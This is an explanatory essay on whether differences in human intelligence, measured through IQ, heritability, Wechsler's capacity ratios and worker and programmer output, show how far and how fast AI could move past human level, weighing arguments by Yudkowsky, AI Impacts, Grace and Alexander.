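# What Differences in Human Intelligence Imply About Minds Smarter Than Any Human

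## What is the human range, and what would lie beyond it?

For more than a century, psychologists have measured differences in how well people reason, learn and solve problems. The human range is the span of cognitive performance from the least able people to the most able. Several writers on artificial intelligence have looked to this range for clues about superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains of interest.

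Writers disagree about how large the human range is. In *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, places everyone from the "village idiot" to Einstein on a short stretch of a much longer line. AI Impacts, a research project on how AI may develop, concludes in *The range of human intelligence* that the human range is large compared with the space below it. The blog post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) compares Yudkowsky's argument with data from the researcher Katja Grace on how long computers took to go from mediocre to excellent human play in various games.

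The dispute matters because these writers want to know whether machines will stop near human level and, if not, how quickly they will pass through it. If the human range is narrow, a machine that matches the least able people might soon overtake the most able, leaving little time to adjust. If the range is wide, machines are more likely to spend a long time within it. The essay *Plenty of Room Above Us* calls the human level "a minor pit stop" on the way to whatever physics allows. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* finds no nontrivial lower bound on the time a machine would need to reach superhuman capability. Neither claim follows merely from the fact that people differ, and understanding why requires some background on what mental tests measure and what genetic studies of test scores can show.

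### General intelligence and IQ

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reports that researchers have replicated this consistently since. The largest check it describes is John Carroll's reanalysis of more than 400 studies, some of them by researchers who had claimed to find no general factor. In every study, test scores correlated positively and a general component accounted for around 40% of the differences in people's performance, sometimes more. Psychologists call this component general intelligence, or *g*. The remaining differences come from abilities in narrower domains such as memory or speed, skills specific to one test, and measurement error, which includes the effect of having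 a good day.

What produces *g* is unknown. It is a statistical factor, and nobody has found a single property of the brain that corresponds to it. Godfrey Thomson, an early critic of Spearman, worked out how the same pattern of correlations could arise without a general factor. But the pattern itself is hard to dispute. When a large group takes two different batteries of varied tests, the two *g* factors correlate highly, so the ranking of people depends little on which tests are used. The ranking is also fairly stable over a lifetime. Deary and colleagues give a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7 between scores at age 11 and at about 80. The human range therefore reflects something fairly durable. But *g* covers only 40% of the differences, and the person who is best at verbal reasoning need not be the best at spatial memory.

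IQ is the usual way to report where someone stands. An IQ score states a person's rank on mental tests within a reference population, on a scale that test makers set to have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The standard deviation (SD) is the usual measure of spread around an average. In a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, about 68% of cases lie within one SD of the mean, which for IQ is the stretch from 85 to 115. An IQ of 130 is two SD above the mean, and the curve puts about 1 person in 44 at or above it. Each further step of 15 points is the same number of points but a much bigger jump in rarity. About 1 person in 6 reaches 115, and only about 1 in 740 reaches 145. (Real tests become unreliable that far out, since so few people are available for comparison.)

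An IQ score is a rank, so it depends on who else is in the comparison. *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* (Lala and Feldman, 2024) cites an 18-point rise in American IQ between 1947 and 2002, part of a pattern across several countries known as the Flynn effect. Test makers periodically reset the average to 100, so the rise does not show up in the scores people receive. A performance that was average in 2002 would have scored roughly 118 by the standards of 1947.

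### Order, equal steps and a true zero

It is meaningless to say that someone with an IQ of 150 is 50% more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100. The psychologist S. S. Stevens explained why in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), which classified scales by how much an analyst can change the numbers without losing information.

The finishing order of a race is an ordinal scale. It shows only who beat whom, not whether the winner was ahead by a stride or a minute. An official could relabel first, second and third as 1, 5 and 90 without changing the order.

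Celsius is an interval scale. Its steps are equal, so the rise from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the rise from 20 to 30, but its zero is the freezing point of water, chosen for convenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Measurement in Science* points out that an object at 60 °C is therefore not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. The ratio between the two readings depends on the scale. In Fahrenheit they are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6. On the Kelvin scale, which starts from absolute zero, the hotter object's temperature is about 10% higher.

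Kilograms form a ratio scale, with equal steps and a zero that means no mass. A person who weighs 80 kg is twice as heavy as a child who weighs 40 kg, and the ratio is the same in pounds.

Stevens classed intelligence tests as ordinal scales, adding that they are intended to approximate interval scales and can be used without defining zero intelligence. Strictly, then, psychologists cannot assume that the step from 100 to 115 represents the same difference as the step from 130 to 145. He conceded that they calculate means and standard deviations anyway, often with fruitful results. Statisticians have objected to his scheme from the start, and Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who use it to guide data analysis ignore the classical criticisms. They object to the scheme as a guide to analysis, which does not give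 IQ the true zero it would need for ratios of scores to be meaningful.

Stevens also remarked in passing that psychologists seldom look for a true zero because the human attributes they measure usually exist in an amount that is large compared with its variation, much like everyday temperature. The range from −10 °C to 35 °C feels enormous, but in kelvins it runs only from about 263 to 308. If intelligence is like that, people differ by a small fraction of what they all have. Stevens offered no measurement in support, and IQ scores could not provide one. AI Impacts looks instead at performance on particular tasks and reports the opposite impression, that on most tasks people range from complete inability to world-champion level.

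### Alleles, heritability and additive variance

People differ in test scores partly because they differ genetically. At many places in the genome, the DNA sequence comes in alternative versions called alleles. Deary and colleagues conclude from studies that each included more than 200,000 people that very many of these places affect intelligence, each by a tiny amount.

If each allele a person carries raises or lowers the score by a small average amount, regardless of the rest of the genome, then adding up these effects gives each person a genetic total. The variance of those totals across people (the square of their standard deviation) is the additive genetic variance. A simple sum misses some genetic effects, such as epistasis, in which the effect of one variant depends on which others are present. Breeders care most about the additive part because parents pass on individual alleles but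 mostly break up the combinations, so the sum best predicts the offspring.

Heritability is the share of the differences in a trait within a population that goes with genetic differences. In the narrow form that breeders use, the formula in Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, is

h² = V_A / V_P

where V_A is the additive genetic variance and V_P is the total variance of the trait. For IQ the standard deviation is 15, so the total variance is 225. A heritability of 0.5 would assign about 112 of that to additive genetic differences and leave the remainder to everything else. It would not mean that half of any one person's intelligence comes from genes.

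Heritability estimates for intelligence vary with the people studied and the method used. Deary and colleagues give about 50% for pooled twin and family studies of all ages, 70% or slightly more for some adult samples, and as little as 20 to 30% for children. Lala and Feldman think the standard figures are too high because parents pass on culture as well as genes, and they cite models with cultural transmission that lower the estimate to between 29% and 42%. This disagreement matters less here than it does for many other purposes, because even a perfectly accurate figure would describe differences within one population at one time and would set no limit on the trait.

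A trait can be thoroughly genetic and still have low heritability. Genes build the human hand, but *Genes, Heritability, ‘Race’, and Intelligence* observes that most of the variation in finger number comes from accidents with tools and machines. Heritability can also change when genes don't. If genetic and environmental differences in a population each contribute a variance of 100, heritability is 0.5. If better schooling for the worst-off then halves the environmental variance, heritability rises to 0.67, and people may well have become more capable. In the Flynn effect, real scores rose 18 points in 55 years, far too fast for genetic change, even though the trait has substantial heritability.

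Heritability does help a breeder predict the effect of one generation of selection. Hill gives the rule that the response equals heritability times the selection differential, the margin by which the chosen parents exceed the average. If the parents are 10 units above average and heritability is 0.5, their offspring should average 5 units above it. But selection changes how common each allele is, so forecasting later generations formally requires more information, and the rule doesn't show where the process would end. American dairy cows have moved far from their 1957 average under this kind of selection.

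### Three questions that need separate answers

Most confusion about what human differences imply comes from failing to distinguish the width of the human range, the headroom of the human design, and the reach of intelligence in general. Headroom is the distance between the best humans so far and the best that a given kind of mind could reach. For the human kind, that best would be a brain still recognisably human, perhaps with a more favourable set of alleles or fewer harmful mutations than anyone has yet had. Intelligence in general includes minds built very differently, and its boundary would be a hard ceiling, a limit set by physics or logic that no redesign can pass.

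Running speed shows that the range among humans, the limit of the human body and the speed a machine can reach are separate questions. AI Impacts estimates that the fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and about four times as fast over a mile. That gap doesn't reveal how much faster a human could ever run, which depends on muscle, bone and tendon. The champions might be very close to that limit or well short of it. An airliner cruises at around 900 km/h, some twenty times the top speed of the best sprinter, and it would do so wherever the human limit lay and even if everyone ran at the same pace. Its speed is also no evidence that anyone will run a faster 100 metres.

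Comparing intelligence with speed makes intelligence seem easier to measure than it is. The same ratio scale of speed applies to runners and jets, but AI Impacts concedes that no good measure of cognitive performance works across different organisms, let alone across all possible minds. So a claim that the human range is "narrow" or "wide" is incomplete unless it specifies what the range is being compared with. AI Impacts compares it with the range below humans and explicitly sets aside how far intelligence extends above them. Yudkowsky's scale continues past Einstein, so the human range is narrow on it partly because of what he supposes lies above. The two could agree on every fact about people and still disagree about whether the human range is narrow.

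The human range is evidence of how far intelligence could rise beyond it only when combined with an explanation of why people differ, because the same bell curve of test scores fits two explanations with different implications. If people differ because each inherits a small random subset of many helpful alleles, then nobody has come close to having them all, and the best humans so far are well below what those alleles could produce together. If people differ mainly because some brains carry more damage than others, the ablest people may be the least damaged, and repairing the damage would raise everyone to about their level but no further.

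How fast machines will cross the human range is a separate question, because it depends on engineering effort. One common argument is that human brains are nearly identical in design, so getting a machine from the bottom of the range to the top should take little work. AI Impacts gives a counterexample in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*. A dead person's brain can closely resemble a living person's, and machines passed the dead person's level of performance years ago, but this was no sign that they would soon shoot past the living.

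## Is the distance between an ordinary person and a genius small?

Supporters of a narrow human range usually begin with a diagram. In his essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky contrasts two versions. The everyday version is a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. In the version he prefers, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all stand near the left, the last two almost touching, and the line continues far to the right. When he showed this version at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the diagram in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and warned that an AI's progress might look like a sudden leap merely because people treat the village idiot and Einstein as opposite ends of the scale.

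Written out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Human brains share one design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them are minor adjustments. (Observation.)
2. A chimpanzee's brain differs from a human brain far more than two human brains differ from each other, and a mouse's brain differs more still. (Observation, although nobody has an agreed unit for the difference.)
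3. The village idiot and Einstein are therefore close together in intelligence, compared with the gap between either of them and a chimpanzee. (Inference.)
4. Minds far beyond Einstein are possible. (Inference, and independent of steps 1 to 3.)
5. A team that has built a machine as capable as the village idiot has done almost all the work needed to match Einstein. (Inference.)
6. AI will therefore cross the human range quickly. (Inference, with the added assumption that developers keep up their pace.)

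Yudkowsky's essay argues for the first four steps. AI Impacts treats the claims about effort and speed as an extension that some writers add.

As evidence for step 4, he offers a Jupiter Brain, a computer the size of a planet, and various superminds from science fiction, though he admits that generalising from fiction is a fallacy. His better evidence is that evolution shaped the human brain for hunting and for arguing over the meat, and that the brain does science badly. A person struggles to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper, even with trillions of synapses firing. This is a reason to expect that some kind of mind could be much smarter than Einstein, but it isn't evidence about how far Einstein is from other people.

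The weak points are steps 3 and 5, where "distance" changes its meaning. Design distance is how much one brain would have to change to become the other. Performance distance is the difference in what the two can do. Engineering distance is the work it would take to get a machine from the lower level to the higher. Two systems can be close by one of these measures and far apart by another. One wrong character can stop a computer program from running at all, so the working and broken versions are almost identical in design and as far apart as possible in performance. The engineering distance is a few seconds of work for someone who has the working version, but may be years for someone who has never seen one.

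Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, at first found the narrow-range argument very convincing. He thought the gap between an average person and Einstein was trivial next to the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee by any objective measure, such as evolutionary work, neuron count, brain structure or task performance. The first three describe design, but the dispute is about task performance, the only one that concerns what people can do.

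### How far away is the chimpanzee?

Yudkowsky remarks that a chimpanzee couldn't tell Einstein from the village idiot. That is probably true, but it is a poor test of how far apart the two are. Someone who knows no Mandarin can't tell a great Chinese poet from a dull one, but only because they don't know the language.

His list of brain parts doesn't separate people from chimpanzees either, since chimpanzees have all three. Yudkowsky himself now stresses the similarity. He and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and its online supplement includes an answer titled *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* According to this answer, human and chimpanzee brains look very similar on the inside, and humans have no special engineering module. There are some wiring differences, and the human prefrontal cortex is more developed, but the main difference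 in gross anatomy is that human brains are three or four times larger. (The wiring may matter more than that suggests. UTMB, a medical university in Texas, points readers to a comparison with chimpanzees and macaques that found human-specific connections in regions linked to language and social cognition.)

Yudkowsky and Soares use the similarity to argue for threshold effects. In a nuclear pile, a little more uranium can raise the number of new neutrons each neutron produces from just below one to just above it, so that the reaction runs away instead of dying out. Brains in the human lineage likewise grew in small steps until a huge gap in ability opened, quite quickly by evolutionary standards. Another answer in the supplement, *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, adds that an observer who looked only at the brains would struggle to tell which kind could build a society capable of landing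 on the moon.

This weakens step 3. If inspecting brains tells us so little about the difference in ability between a chimpanzee and an astronaut, then the similarity of two human brains can't establish that their owners are close in ability. A small change in design may have large effects within a species too. Step 5 fares better. If modest changes in a brain can bring large gains, modest changes in a machine might do the same, and making a machine three or four times larger is easy. According to the supplement, GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has about 1.5 billion adjustable parameters, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, released four years later, is 1.8 trillion. But a parameter is not a neuron, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody knows where the thresholds for AI lie. They also say that their warning requires only that AI systems keep improving until they surpass people,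 however long that takes.

Some of the gap between humans and chimpanzees may come from culture rather than individual brains. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, points out that chimpanzees have better working memory than people and apparently beat them at certain video games, including some with complex mazes. But people have language, a strong tendency to learn from one another, and an unusual willingness to cooperate within their group, which let them build up knowledge and technology over thousands of years. Early humans presumably had much the same potential to learn physics as people do now, but the subject did not exist yet. Vinding concludes that most of the leap in understanding came between early and modern humans, through culture, and that this was a step from zero to one that can't be repeated.

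If he is right, comparing a chimpanzee with a civilisation that has spacecraft greatly overstates the difference between one chimpanzee brain and one human brain. The part of the scale below the village idiot shrinks, and the human range takes up a larger share of the whole. But the capacity for culture is itself a large difference between brains. Almost every human child can absorb the surrounding culture, while chimpanzees raised in human homes have learned no physics. Language can arrive only once, but that doesn't rule out some other step of comparable size.

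### From zero to world champion

AI Impacts disputes step 3, arguing that the human range starts at zero on most tasks on the grounds that people in a coma fail at nearly everything. It adds that people who can't do a task are not usually isolated outliers. It expects to find people at every level from complete failure to excellence, even at recognising a cat.

The coma case proves little, since a mouse can be comatose too, and by that standard every species' range of intelligence would start at zero. The claim about people in between is more interesting, but AI Impacts offers it as an impression. Its evidence about healthy people is how much more the best performers produce than mediocre ones, and the decades machines took to advance through the range of human skill at several games.

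The answer depends largely on the task used to measure the distance. In theoretical physics, an ordinary person and a chimpanzee both score about zero, and Einstein is far above both. In finding a way through a forest, all three might do about equally well. In conversation, the two humans are close together and the chimpanzee is far behind. A defender of the diagram can fairly object to using physics as the test, because people count as geniuses for doing what almost nobody else can. A test of whether someone discovered general relativity would separate Einstein from nearly everyone else, however similar their minds might be.

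Yudkowsky and Soares answer a related objection in *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?* If one sibling is better at composing music and the other at writing novels, it isn't obvious who is smarter. But if one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand things, it seems silly to insist that they are equally smart. This is a reasonable way to rank minds, but the diagram also depends on the distances between them, which counting skills doesn't provide.

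On the chess rating scale, which covers both beginners and machines, the spacing looks like the reverse of Yudkowsky's. Vinding puts an early beginner at about 300 points on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. Magnus Carlsen holds the human record at 2882, and estimates for a perfect player are around 3600, so the best human is some 2,600 points above the beginner and only about 700 below perfection. But equal steps in Elo mean equal odds of winning, which is not the same as equal differences in thinking ability, and a player 700 points behind would still score less than 2% against the stronger one. Chess also has fixed rules and a best possible result, while science may have no such limit until far above Einstein.

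### Broken rocket cars

Even if people were close together in every respect, step 5 would not follow. Katja Grace explains why on AI Impacts with an analogy. A yard is full of rocket cars that look alike, but some reach a few hundred miles per hour and others barely crawl. A visitor is building a car at home that is still slower than all of them. Because the cars in the yard are so similar, the visitor wrongly concludes that once the home-made car reaches two miles per hour, it should soon be as fast as the best.

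The visitor is mistaken because the slow cars have broken fuel tanks. Mending a tank takes an afternoon, since the broken car already contains nearly all the design work behind a fast one. Getting from the first car that can move at two miles per hour to a rocket car might take two centuries. In Grace's terms, the fast cars in the yard are better instantiations of the same design, and the visitor needs a better design. If clever people are likewise better instantiations, an AI developer can infer almost nothing about engineering distance from the small design distance between them and everyone else.

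A reader objected to Grace's comparison of dead and living brains because a dead brain lacks the electrical activity that matters most. Grace agreed, and said her point was that brains with similar structures can still differ in important ways, and that this applies to clever and dull brains too. The same reader asked whether computers might quickly become better copies of their own design. She replied that the leading AI system is by definition the best that anyone has built, and that with so much effort going into the field, it would be strange for developers to have a good design but only broken copies of it.

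That reply, from 2015, is less persuasive now. OpenAI kept largely the same architecture when it went from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but gave the new model about a hundred times as many parameters and much more training. GPT-3 was far more capable, even though GPT-2 was not a broken version of it and OpenAI had not fundamentally redesigned the model. Grace's two categories leave out growth, which the threshold argument relies on.

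Grace's main point still holds, because it is about what differences in ability are evidence for. New harmful mutations enter the population in every generation, and natural selection gradually removes them. If they affect intelligence, people will differ in ability whether better brains are easy to design or nearly impossible, so the differences aren't evidence for either. Grace allows an exception if the damage from a typical mutation happens to correspond to the difficulty of designing a slightly smarter human. AI Impacts also describes findings that would be more informative. For instance, if people became substantially smarter by spending more energy on thinking, that would suggest large gains from scaling up. The argument about rocket cars doesn't settle whether mutations explain much of the difference between ordinary people and geniuses, which is a question for genetics.

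### Alexander's attempts at an explanation

Alexander used the speed of progress in Go to support the narrow-range view in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016). After seeing Grace's evidence that machines had improved gradually in many fields, he looked for a way to reconcile it with his earlier argument in a post on Slate Star Codex.

He first considers harmful mutations and finds the explanation unsatisfying. Mutations might explain why people differ, but not why the differences should be noticeable next to the gap between a mouse and an average person, which still seems immeasurably greater. His objection is about performance distance, which Grace never meant the argument to measure.

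Alexander next supposes that the brain is specialised hardware which most people can't turn to new purposes. A brain catching a ball solves difficult equations in milliseconds, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. He imagines a girl with a $5,000 gaming computer that her parents have locked so that it runs only Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of blocks, and it manages a couple of operations per second on a machine capable of billions. Weak chess players may use their brains in the same roundabout way, while strong players use much more of the hardware. This is the most useful of his suggestions because it would explain how a large performance distance can arise with hardly any design distance.

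It also predicts that people should differ much less at tasks the brain evolved to do. Alexander thinks driving counts against this. Driving depends on evolved abilities such as recognising objects and steering around them, but his impression in 2017 was that self-driving cars had stalled somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best. The example is imperfect, since the brain didn't evolve to drive, and the worst drivers may be drunk or untrained.

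Alexander then suggests that machines may spend little time at human level in any single ability. A self-driving car might have far better reflexes than a person but cope far worse with ice or an animal in the road, so its average would fall within the range of human drivers. He accepts that this happens but finds it surprising that the average falls there so often. One of his readers gave the good answer that people hold contests between humans and machines only when both sides have a chance, so nobody holds one for compiling spreadsheets. If so, the choice of contests makes the human range look wider than it is.

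Finally, Alexander considers the possibility that Hofstadter was right and humans are so far beyond other animals that even modest variation among humans covers a great distance. He makes up a "Zoological IQ" on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If it took five years to bring a machine up to the chimpanzee's 20 points, it would take another 45 at the same rate to reach Einstein, including about 37 to get from the village idiot to Einstein.

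The numbers are made up, so Alexander looks for a real measure to replace them. The encephalization quotient compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is bigger by ratio (a factor of five against a factor of three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is bigger by subtraction (five units against two). Alexander doesn't know which comparison to use, and the measure itself provides no basis for choosing.

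He also compares raw brain volumes. In a sample of 46 men, they ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, and he considers this spread of 450 about equal to the gap between the smallest of those brains and a chimpanzee's. But he puts chimpanzee brains at 275 to 500, which makes the gap 550 to 775. Adjusting for chimpanzees' smaller bodies, as he proposes, narrows it a little. He rightly calls this comparison a very weak proxy, since a damaged brain can be of normal size.

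His comparison with whales illustrates the difficulty. If we subtract their weights, two subspecies of blue whale differ by more than a bacterium and an elephant do. If we divide instead, the elephant is more than a billion billion times heavier than the bacterium, while the larger whale is at most a few times heavier than the smaller. Whales are therefore the group of animals that varies most in size by the first measure and one of the more uniform by the second. The village idiot and Einstein could likewise be far apart by one measure and close together by another, and without a scale for intelligence nobody can say that either description is the correct one.

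A wide range of human intelligence wouldn't necessarily be reassuring. Alexander points out that if evolution raised humans so far above chimpanzees in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic invention exists. He compares it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding more hydrogen. Machines could then cross even a wide range quickly, because a large gain in performance would take little additional engineering.

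### Shared abilities and trained reasoning

Much of the disagreement eases if one treats intelligence as several abilities rather than a single quantity. Einstein and the village idiot both learned their native language without formal lessons, and both can work out what other people want and believe and know that a dropped cup will fall. The diagram is roughly accurate for abilities like these, since humans bunch together and chimpanzees lag well behind in several of them. But slow, deliberate reasoning depends heavily on practice and on methods that earlier generations worked out, such as algebra and controlled experiment, and here Einstein may belong far to the right of the village idiot.

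In the comments on his post, Alexander said he was thinking of two people who both understand a task but perform very differently. His example was Raven's matrices, puzzles in which people complete a pattern of shapes. A reader replied that learning could explain even this, and compared an average adult with a newborn. The newborn can't tell the shapes apart because it hasn't yet learned to group edges into shapes and shapes into patterns, not because its brain is inferior. The reader thought Einstein had simply added a few more layers of grouping. But people's rankings on mental tests stay fairly stable from childhood to old age, which training alone would not obviously produce.

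Most comparisons between people mix intelligence with training. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) uses chess to argue that machines cross the human range slowly, and a commenter on it objected that a strong chess player is both intelligent and highly trained. Suppose developers train a language model on text of every kind and then give it extra training on British history. Its history scores would rise a lot, but the rise would reflect the extra training and wouldn't show the model's general ability. To measure the human range in general intelligence, one would have to compare people with equal training, or with none. The gap between a casual player and a grandmaster is the wrong evidence because it includes differences in training, and it may be much wider than the gap in general intelligence that the narrow-range argument is about.

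Grace herself gives a reason why general AI might move faster than chess programs did. Doubling a chess program's hardware adds only 30 to 60 Elo points, and she estimates the gain from doubling a brain's size for comparison. Brain size varies among people with a standard deviation (SD) of about 10%, so on a logarithmic scale a doubling is about seven SD. The correlation between brain size and intelligence is roughly one third, so seven SD of size corresponds to about two SD of intelligence. She puts that at around 300 Elo points, at least five times what a chess program gains from doubled hardware. If AI came to scale as brains do, it might pass through the human range much faster than the game-playing programs did. Grace rightly calls the correlations problematic. A correlation among people doesn't show what enlarging a brain would do, and nobody has a brain seven SD above average to check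 the estimate against.

More recent writers tend to put less weight on the diagram. AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, says only that human intelligence "maybe" occupies a small part of the possible range, much as human height is a small part of the range of sizes in the universe, and that AI would then probably pass through the human range quickly. The most important reason it gives to expect superintelligence within years of human-level AI is that AI systems will increasingly do the work of improving AI, which could happen even if the distance between the village idiot and Einstein is large.

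## How many times better are the best people than the worst?

Arguments about where to place the village idiot and Einstein on a line rarely use measurements. The psychologist David Wechsler, whose intelligence tests later became the standard ones for adults, had already tried to measure how much the least and most able people differ in *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935). He concluded that they differ by surprisingly little.

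He searched the literature for traits that other researchers had measured in large groups, and used some ninety studies of between about 200 and nearly 100,000 people. For each trait he took the second-highest and the second-lowest person in every thousand and divided the higher value by the lower. Dropping the very top and bottom person gives some protection against freak cases and recording errors. Wechsler preferred this method to the standard deviation (SD) because hardly any of his data followed a normal curve. Stephenson (1936), in *The Range of Human Capacities*, a review with the same title as the book, lists some of the results:

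| Trait | Ratio of second-highest to second-lowest in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Calcium in the blood | 1.26 |
| Height (American soldiers) | 1.28 |
| Neck circumference | 1.53 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| IQ | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Learning a substitution code | 3.81 |

Temperature and blood calcium barely vary because the body regulates them, and large deviations are fatal. Performances vary more, with ratios in the table between two and four to one. These ratios are small partly because Wechsler needed a number for every person in a sample, so he relied on activities that nearly everybody can do to some degree, such as tapping, stringing discs, sorting cards and running 60 metres. A ratio can't become very large while its lower number stays well above zero.

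Later research usually reports SDs, so a rough conversion is useful. In a normal distribution, the second-highest and second-lowest people in a thousand are each about 2.9 SD from the average. If c is the SD divided by the average, Wechsler's ratio is

(1 + 2.9c) / (1 − 2.9c)

A ratio of two then corresponds to an SD of about 11% of the average, and a ratio of three to about 17%.

The rows for body temperature and IQ don't belong in the table, since neither scale has a true zero. In kelvins the temperature ratio would be below 1.01. On today's IQ scale, people 2.9 SD above and below the average score about 143 and 57, a ratio of 2.5, but if test makers had chosen an average of 500 and an SD of 100, the same two people would score 790 and 210, a ratio of 3.8. (In 1935 testers often divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age, which does give ratios, but they are ratios of ages.)

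Stephenson thought the method sound and agreed that people differ less than most of us imagine, but he doubted that the small ratios would hold for mental work. About 400 students a year took an intelligence test for entry to University College London, and he put the low and high scores at 50 and 400, or eight to one, even though applicants should have differed less than the general population. The ratio was large because the test allowed only two hours for several hundred questions. Slow students ran out of time, while quick ones got 400 right. Stephenson added that a longer test would widen the gap further. That is true of the gap in points, but if both students kept up their pace for four hours, they would score 100 and 800, which is still eight to one. His more important point was that the ratio depends on what one counts as a unit.

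Wechsler's sample of soldiers also excluded women and, presumably, men the army had rejected for being too short. More importantly for the dispute over the diagram, the second-best person in a thousand is much less exceptional than Einstein, since a town of 20,000 has about forty people who are at least that good.

The word "capacities" in the title can mislead too. *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, a post from the psychologist Eric Turkheimer's Genetics and Human Agency project, criticizes Wechsler for using "capacity" as a synonym for "ability". A car boot's capacity is how much luggage it can hold, but Wechsler's measurements were like counting the suitcases in it on a particular day. His ratios compare what people could do when tested, after whatever schooling and practice they had received. They don't measure how much better any of those people might have become.

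### Output at work

Sorting cards takes minutes and uses few skills. Studies of employees measure something closer to what people mean by talent. Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual Differences in Output Variability as a Function of Job Complexity*, tested whether workers differ more in output when their job requires them to process more information. In jobs other than sales, they found that the SD of output was about 19% of the average when complexity was low, 32% when it was medium and 48% when it was high. Output varied considerably more among salespeople.

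Converting these figures to Wechsler's measure requires a guess about the shape of the distribution. The log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve, is a better candidate than a bell curve for output itself, because it has a long tail of high values and never falls below zero. With these SDs, it gives ratios of about 3 for simple jobs, 6 for medium ones and 14 for complex ones. A bell curve gives about 3.5 for simple jobs and 27 for medium ones, but it can't be the right curve because it puts the second-worst worker in a thousand below zero output in complex jobs. On the log-normal estimates, the ratio for simple jobs is close to Wechsler's ratio for card sorting, and the ratio for complex jobs is much higher.

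The gap between 27 and 6 for medium jobs also shows how easily these ratios change. On the bell curve, the second-best worker in a thousand produces only 1.9 times the average. The ratio reaches 27 because the second-worst worker produces almost nothing, so a slight change in that worker's output would change the ratio enormously. Comparing the best people with the average is a better way to measure how exceptional they are.

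Hunter and colleagues adjusted the raw data for measurement error and selection. Measurement error exaggerates the differences between workers, since a good week makes an ordinary worker look excellent. Selection hides some of the differences, because employers try not to hire people who would do the job badly. If a profession admitted only people with an IQ above 115, the SD of IQ within it would be about 7 points instead of 15, and the correlation between IQ and success in the job would look weaker than if anyone could enter. Adjusting for selection widens the spread, but only to that of a comparison group such as applicants. It can't show how people picked at random would do in a complex job, where most of them would presumably produce nothing.

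How workers are paid may also affect how much their output varies. Schmidt and Hunter reported in 1983 that output varied less among workers on piece rates, who earn more when they produce more, than among workers on hourly pay. They concluded that incentives reduce the differences between workers. *Between-Worker Variability in Output under Piece-Rate versus Hourly Pay Systems* (Judiesch and Schmidt, 2000) later re-examined that conclusion. If incentives do have this effect, some of the spread under hourly pay reflects how hard people choose to work.

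### The programmer who took 170 hours

The most famous ratio comes from software. In 1966 Grant and Sackman asked twelve experienced programmers to write and debug two programs, one to solve a maze and one to evaluate algebraic expressions. They wanted to compare work at a terminal with work in batches, where a programmer submitted a job and waited two hours for the result. The differences between the programmers were far more striking than the difference between the two ways of working. The slowest took 170 hours to debug a program and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. A 1968 paper by Sackman, Erikson and Grant made the figure well known.

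But the two programmers had not done the same task. According to Communications of the ACM, the slow one worked in machine language on the batch system, and the fast one worked in a high-level language at a terminal. Dickey, in a 1981 critique, reported that only eight of the twelve already knew the high-level language, and that one group had 4.6 times as much experience with terminals as the other. Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, recalculated the ratio from the original table. Comparing only people who worked under the same conditions reduced it to 14 to 1, and leaving out those who used low-level code reduced it to 9.5 to 1. Prechelt accepts that this still justifies calling the difference an order of magnitude. The software consultancy Construx also defends the tenfold claim in *Origins of 10X*, while conceding the study's flaws.

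Prechelt's more basic objection was that the ratio of slowest to fastest grows with the size of the group, because a larger group is more likely to include someone even slower. He collected work times for 614 people from 61 experiments or parts of experiments, and compared a typical member of the slowest quarter with a typical member of the fastest. The slow person usually took two to three times as long. The ratio between the slower and faster halves was about two, and the standard deviation was typically about half the average time. He also cites a 1984 field study by DeMarco and Lister, which found a ratio of 1.9 between halves among 166 professionals from 35 organisations.

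These figures are all compatible, because the same group of programmers could give a ratio of two or of twenty, depending on which of them are compared and how many are tested. If their times follow a log-normal distribution with an SD of half the average, a typical member of the slower half takes about 1.9 times as long as a typical member of the faster half, and a typical member of the slowest quarter takes about three times as long as one of the fastest quarter. Among twelve people drawn from this distribution, the slowest would typically take about five times as long as the fastest, and among a thousand people about twenty times as long. On Wechsler's measure the ratio would be about 15.

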